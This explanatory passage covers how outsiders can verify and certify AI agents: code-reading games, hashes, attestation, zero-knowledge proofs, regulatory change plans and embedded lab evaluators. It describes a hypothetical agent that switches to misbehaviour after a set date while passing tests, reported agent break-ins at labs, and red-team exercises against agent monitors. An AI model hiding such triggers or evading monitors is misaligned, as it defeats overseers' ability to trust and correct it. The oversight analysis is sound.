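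Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In some tests, the researchers replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy, or scrambled every name in the code. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were given a plain prompt, and the others were told to reason step by step.

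| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Accuracy fell only slightly when the names were scrambled, so the models must have followed the code's logic to some extent. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably score higher. But the question was easy by the standards of this subject, since anyone can answer it for a program without random choices by running ten rounds.

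Even a low error rate gives little protection against a program's owner who wants to deceive the model reading its code. Suppose the model wrongly trusts 12% of programs that will defect, and its errors are independent. An owner who can try 20 versions of a defecting program on the same model has a 92% chance of finding one that the model trusts. A sound proof checker would accept none of them, however many the owner tried.

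Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. Two agents based on Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. Each contest had ten such cycles, and each pairing of agents played ten contests. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped.

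The programs used the opponent's code most in the first cycle. After that they relied mainly on the record of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules similar to copying the opponent's last move. Agents instructed to deceive did not clearly outperform their opponents, and those instructed to cooperate lost only moderate amounts to the others. These results are weak evidence that readable code led to the cooperation, since players can reward and punish each other over ten rounds without seeing any code.

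The results also depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types of agent become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both other types. The experiments did not include formal verification, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by language models can satisfy machine-checkable safety proofs.

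Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give a model the opponent's program and have it write the best reply it can, then improve that reply using game scores and software tests. They describe this as a relaxation of formal verification in which the model acts as an "approximate interpreter" of the other program. They report success in several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Players in such tasks have much less reason to deceive each other than players in the prisoner's dilemma do.

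Glass replaces the programs with short documents in plain English. In each round, one player can share 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides by applying the one that belongs to that player. Nine strategies played in all 81 combinations, and the winner was Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and never sharing came last.

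Two other models judged the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, though an older Claude model judged eight of Fable's cases because Fable's safety filter had blocked them. The result therefore does not depend much on the choice of judge. The nine documents stated their rules openly, so the test doesn't show how the judges would handle a document written to mislead them.

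When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule fits mutual sharing and mutual refusal equally well. Löb's theorem settles the equivalent question for FairBot, but nothing in the documents settles it in Glass's game, where the model acting as judge happened to choose sharing. Glass attributes this outcome to the judge, not the strategy, so a different judge, or a later version of the same one, could choose refusal. An agent whose partners judge it this way could lose their trust even if it hasn't changed.

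All of these methods, whether they use proofs, simulations or language models, assume that the code an agent reads is the code its partner will run. The rules of Tennenholtz's game guarantee this. Outside that game, an owner could publish FairBot's code but run DefectBot, and would then get 3 dollars from every partner that proved that the published program would cooperate.

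## How can an outside party certify a change it did not make?

A developer may refuse to show its weights or source code to an auditor, regulator or customer, and may replace an approved version a week later. An outside certifier therefore needs evidence of which version is running, evidence about that version that doesn't expose the developer's secrets, and a rule for which later changes need new approval.

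### Matching the running version to the inspected one

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. SHA-256, the most widely used, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. An auditor who keeps the hash of the version she examined can later tell whether another file is an exact copy of it. If the hashes differ, she learns only that something changed, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment alters the hash as completely as deleting the guard in the register task.

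The auditor usually reads source code, but the machine runs an executable file that a compiler made from it. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same executable, bit for bit. Developers have to remove accidental differences, such as compilation times and folder names, to make a build reproducible. The auditor can then compile the source herself and compare the hash of her executable with the hash of the one the machine runs.

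The compiler could still be compromised. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and copies the code that does this into every new version of itself that it compiles. The malicious code persists even when the compiler's source is clean. A reproducible build doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because they will all get the same compromised file.

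David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Suppose a developer claims to have made their compiler, the file A, by having it compile its own source, s.

1. The auditor compiles s with the second compiler, which gives a compiler B. B's code differs from A's, because the second compiler translates differently, but B should behave as s prescribes.
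2. The auditor compiles s again, this time with B, which gives C.
3. The auditor compares C with A.

If A matches its source s, A and B implement the same source and translate s into the same file, so C and A are identical. If A contains a back door that is not in s, C lacks it and the files differ. The check misses the back door only if the second compiler inserts the same one. The check also requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same result.

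An auditor usually can't verify a model's weights by rebuilding them, because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the result depend on the order. In the usual 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A hash can show that the weights in use are the ones the auditor tested, but not that they came from the training the developer describes.

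### From signed source to an attested machine

Hashing a file on the developer's disk doesn't show which file the machine has loaded. Attestation supplies that evidence. A chip in the machine holds a secret key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over to it, and the chip combines the result with a number it already stores:

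new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

No software can directly set the value stored in the machine's chip, so a malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of its own loading. To check the machine, the auditor sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored value, and the auditor compares the value with the one the approved programs would produce. The random number prevents the developer from replaying an old answer.

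Suppose the developer of the guarded child rewrites the lines that check each pair of numbers, and an auditor is to certify the update.

| Step | Action | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The developer signs the new source code, and the auditor examines it | The developer's signing key and her own examination |
| Build | Both compile the source and compare hashes | The hash function, and that the compilers don't share a back door |
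| Approval | The auditor signs the hash of the executable | Her own signing key |
| Start | The machine loads the executable, and the chip records its hash | The chip and the first program that runs on it |
| Attestation | The chip signs the record and the auditor's random number | The manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted the chip's key |
| Use | The child signs each pair with a key that only the attested program holds | That nothing alters the child after loading, and that the registers refuse unsigned pairs |

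Signed outputs matter because attestation covers only the machine that the auditor checked. A developer could have that machine attested and do the real work on another. The signature ties each result to the attested machine.

Attestation is weakest against the machine's owner, who is often the party being audited. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. It requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has but a remote attacker does not. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and anyone who holds such a key can forge the chip's signature.

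The chip records only what the machine loaded, so if a self-modifying agent later saves and runs a new Python file, or adds an instruction to its memory, the recorded value stays the same. The remedy is a small fixed program that hashes every new file before the agent may use it and blocks any file without an approved signature. This program becomes part of the trusted base. Someone also has to decide which files need a signature, since requiring one for every remembered fact would make the agent's memory nearly useless.

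### Proofs about weights that stay secret

Developers guard the weights of their best models closely. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short number that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It can then prove statements of this form:

there are weights w that match the commitment, and the model with weights w gives output y on input x.

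To prove a test score, the developer proves the output for each question and then proves that, for example, at least 90 of the 100 outputs are right. The auditor should choose the questions after the developer publishes the commitment, so that nobody can fit the weights to the questions.

Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. A check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s instead picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

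A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only 3n² multiplications. With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to numbers that the verifier never sees. The expensive part is producing the proof, which takes the developer much longer than running the model.

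Proving time has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by their proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The fourth column of the table gives the resulting time for 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Time for 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
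| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | 15 to 24 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model | 0.56, counting only active parameters | – | Yes |

Part of Sable's advantage over zkLLM comes from a faster GPU. Sable also proves a different statement, since it reproduces every rounding step exactly but is not yet zero-knowledge. FlashProve's model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the comparison counts only those. At Sable's rate, proving a score on 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would take one GPU about two to three days. That is practical for a yearly certificate, but not for an agent that changes every hour.

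*NanoZK* (2026) proves a model one layer at a time, in parts whose proofs are each under 4 kilobytes, regardless of the layer's width. An older tool that makes a single proof for the whole computation needed more than 14 megabytes at a width of 512 and ran out of memory at larger widths. The time NanoZK takes to prove attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, still grows with the width, and its reported tests stop at 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2.

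A faster method gives up some secrecy and certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. In the paper's own scheme, the developer commits to every intermediate value of a run and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But the developer has to reveal the weights along that path, and a single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

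If an agent fine-tunes itself, an auditor may want proof of how the new weights were produced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. On a challenge of 512 tokens, proving took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 for the largest. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Any change to the weights requires a new commitment. A real training run processes far more than 512 tokens, so these figures don't show that proving a whole run is practical.

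### Why a proven score does not show safety

A zero-knowledge proof of a test score has all the weaknesses of the test. The child agent that changes its behaviour after a certain date would get a valid proof of a perfect score. If the developer also proves every output after release, customers will know that the committed model produced the wrong pair, but they will still have lost their money. The proofs described above cover only the network's calculations, and an agent can also do damage through a fault in its tools or control code.

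If a developer had a stronger guarantee, such as a formal proof that its agent never writes a wrong pair, it could in principle show in zero knowledge that a proof checker accepts the proof, without revealing the details. Cryptography only lets more people rely on evidence that already exists, so someone would have to find the formal proof first, and nobody knows how to do that for the behaviour of large networks.

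Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations that protect the questions. Google DeepMind researchers write that in one of them, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for tests of cyberattack skills and tests by government bodies. In another evaluation, which used a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute.

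### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software met the problem of frequent changes early. In the United States, a significant change to an approved medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That is slow for software whose makers want to retrain it as new data arrive. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. Under this guidance, a plan has three parts:

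- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided that the new version still detects at least 92% of strokes in a test set the developers have not seen. The company can then release a retrained version that reaches 92% without asking for approval again, but it can't release one that reaches only 90% under the plan. Teaching the software to detect tumours as well is outside the plan and would need a new submission.

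Such a plan sets conditions that a change must meet, and a regulator approves those conditions in advance. The plan is only as reliable as its tests, and testing many candidates on the same scans would inflate the best score, as it does for coding agents.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for grading exams. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a new one after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

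The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it. Under the AI Act, an outside body assesses some systems, but for many high-risk uses the provider does its own assessment. The same company may therefore write the plan, find it adequate and later decide whether a change falls within it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

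Both rules work best when the maker can list the changes it expects, but an agent that rewrites its own scaffold may make changes that nobody listed. A plan for such an agent would have to specify the gate instead, for example by allowing any rewrite that a fixed verifier proves to meet a fixed specification, as in *SEVerA*. It would also have to forbid changes to either. A regulator could reasonably approve that plan for the guarded child, where the specification is one line of arithmetic. For an agent whose gate is a test suite, the regulator would be approving changes it cannot foresee, and the tests may not detect the harmful ones.

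Neither rule is designed for the models that AI companies use internally. The FDA regulates medical devices, and the AI Act exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service.

### What outsiders can inspect at AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access like employees', after agents at both companies had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has since come closer than OpenAI to keeping the promise.

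Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publicly dispute such a removal. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

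OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". Each assessor covers a limited subject. The table draws on the terms collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on the announcements in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

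| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
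| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics think assessors can see far less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo is allowed to tell the public which questions it could not assess and when OpenAI refused to confirm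 a finding. That right is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake a missing finding for a clean result.

The companies still choose their auditors and, in some cases, pay them. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right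 to approve the full text of reports.

### Whether anyone checks each internal change

None of these arrangements requires an outsider's approval before a developer changes an internal model or agent. METR's team at Anthropic can probably look into more changes than any other outside group, but the announced terms don't require Anthropic to wait for the team's verdict before making a change. At OpenAI, the assessors examine a selected training run, a set of tests or a safeguard. According to thezvi, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

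Outside reviews also take time. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Between the report and those reviews, it published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Six people could not read every change at a company where AI writes most of the code, so they would have to review a sample or use AI. The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, who had six days on site, used AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the AI agents they relied on have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

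Auditors can cover more changes by testing the safeguards that every change or action is supposed to pass through. In two three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. This kind of audit is closer to the FDA's approach because it tests the safeguards and relies on them to check individual changes. But it covers an internal change only if the developer can't bypass the safeguards, and the announced terms don't include hardware attestation or any other technical evidence that it can't.

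The law is changing slowly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors usually sample a company's records from a past period to see whether it followed its procedures. They could find that a developer skipped its own checks, but by then an agent may have changed itself many times.
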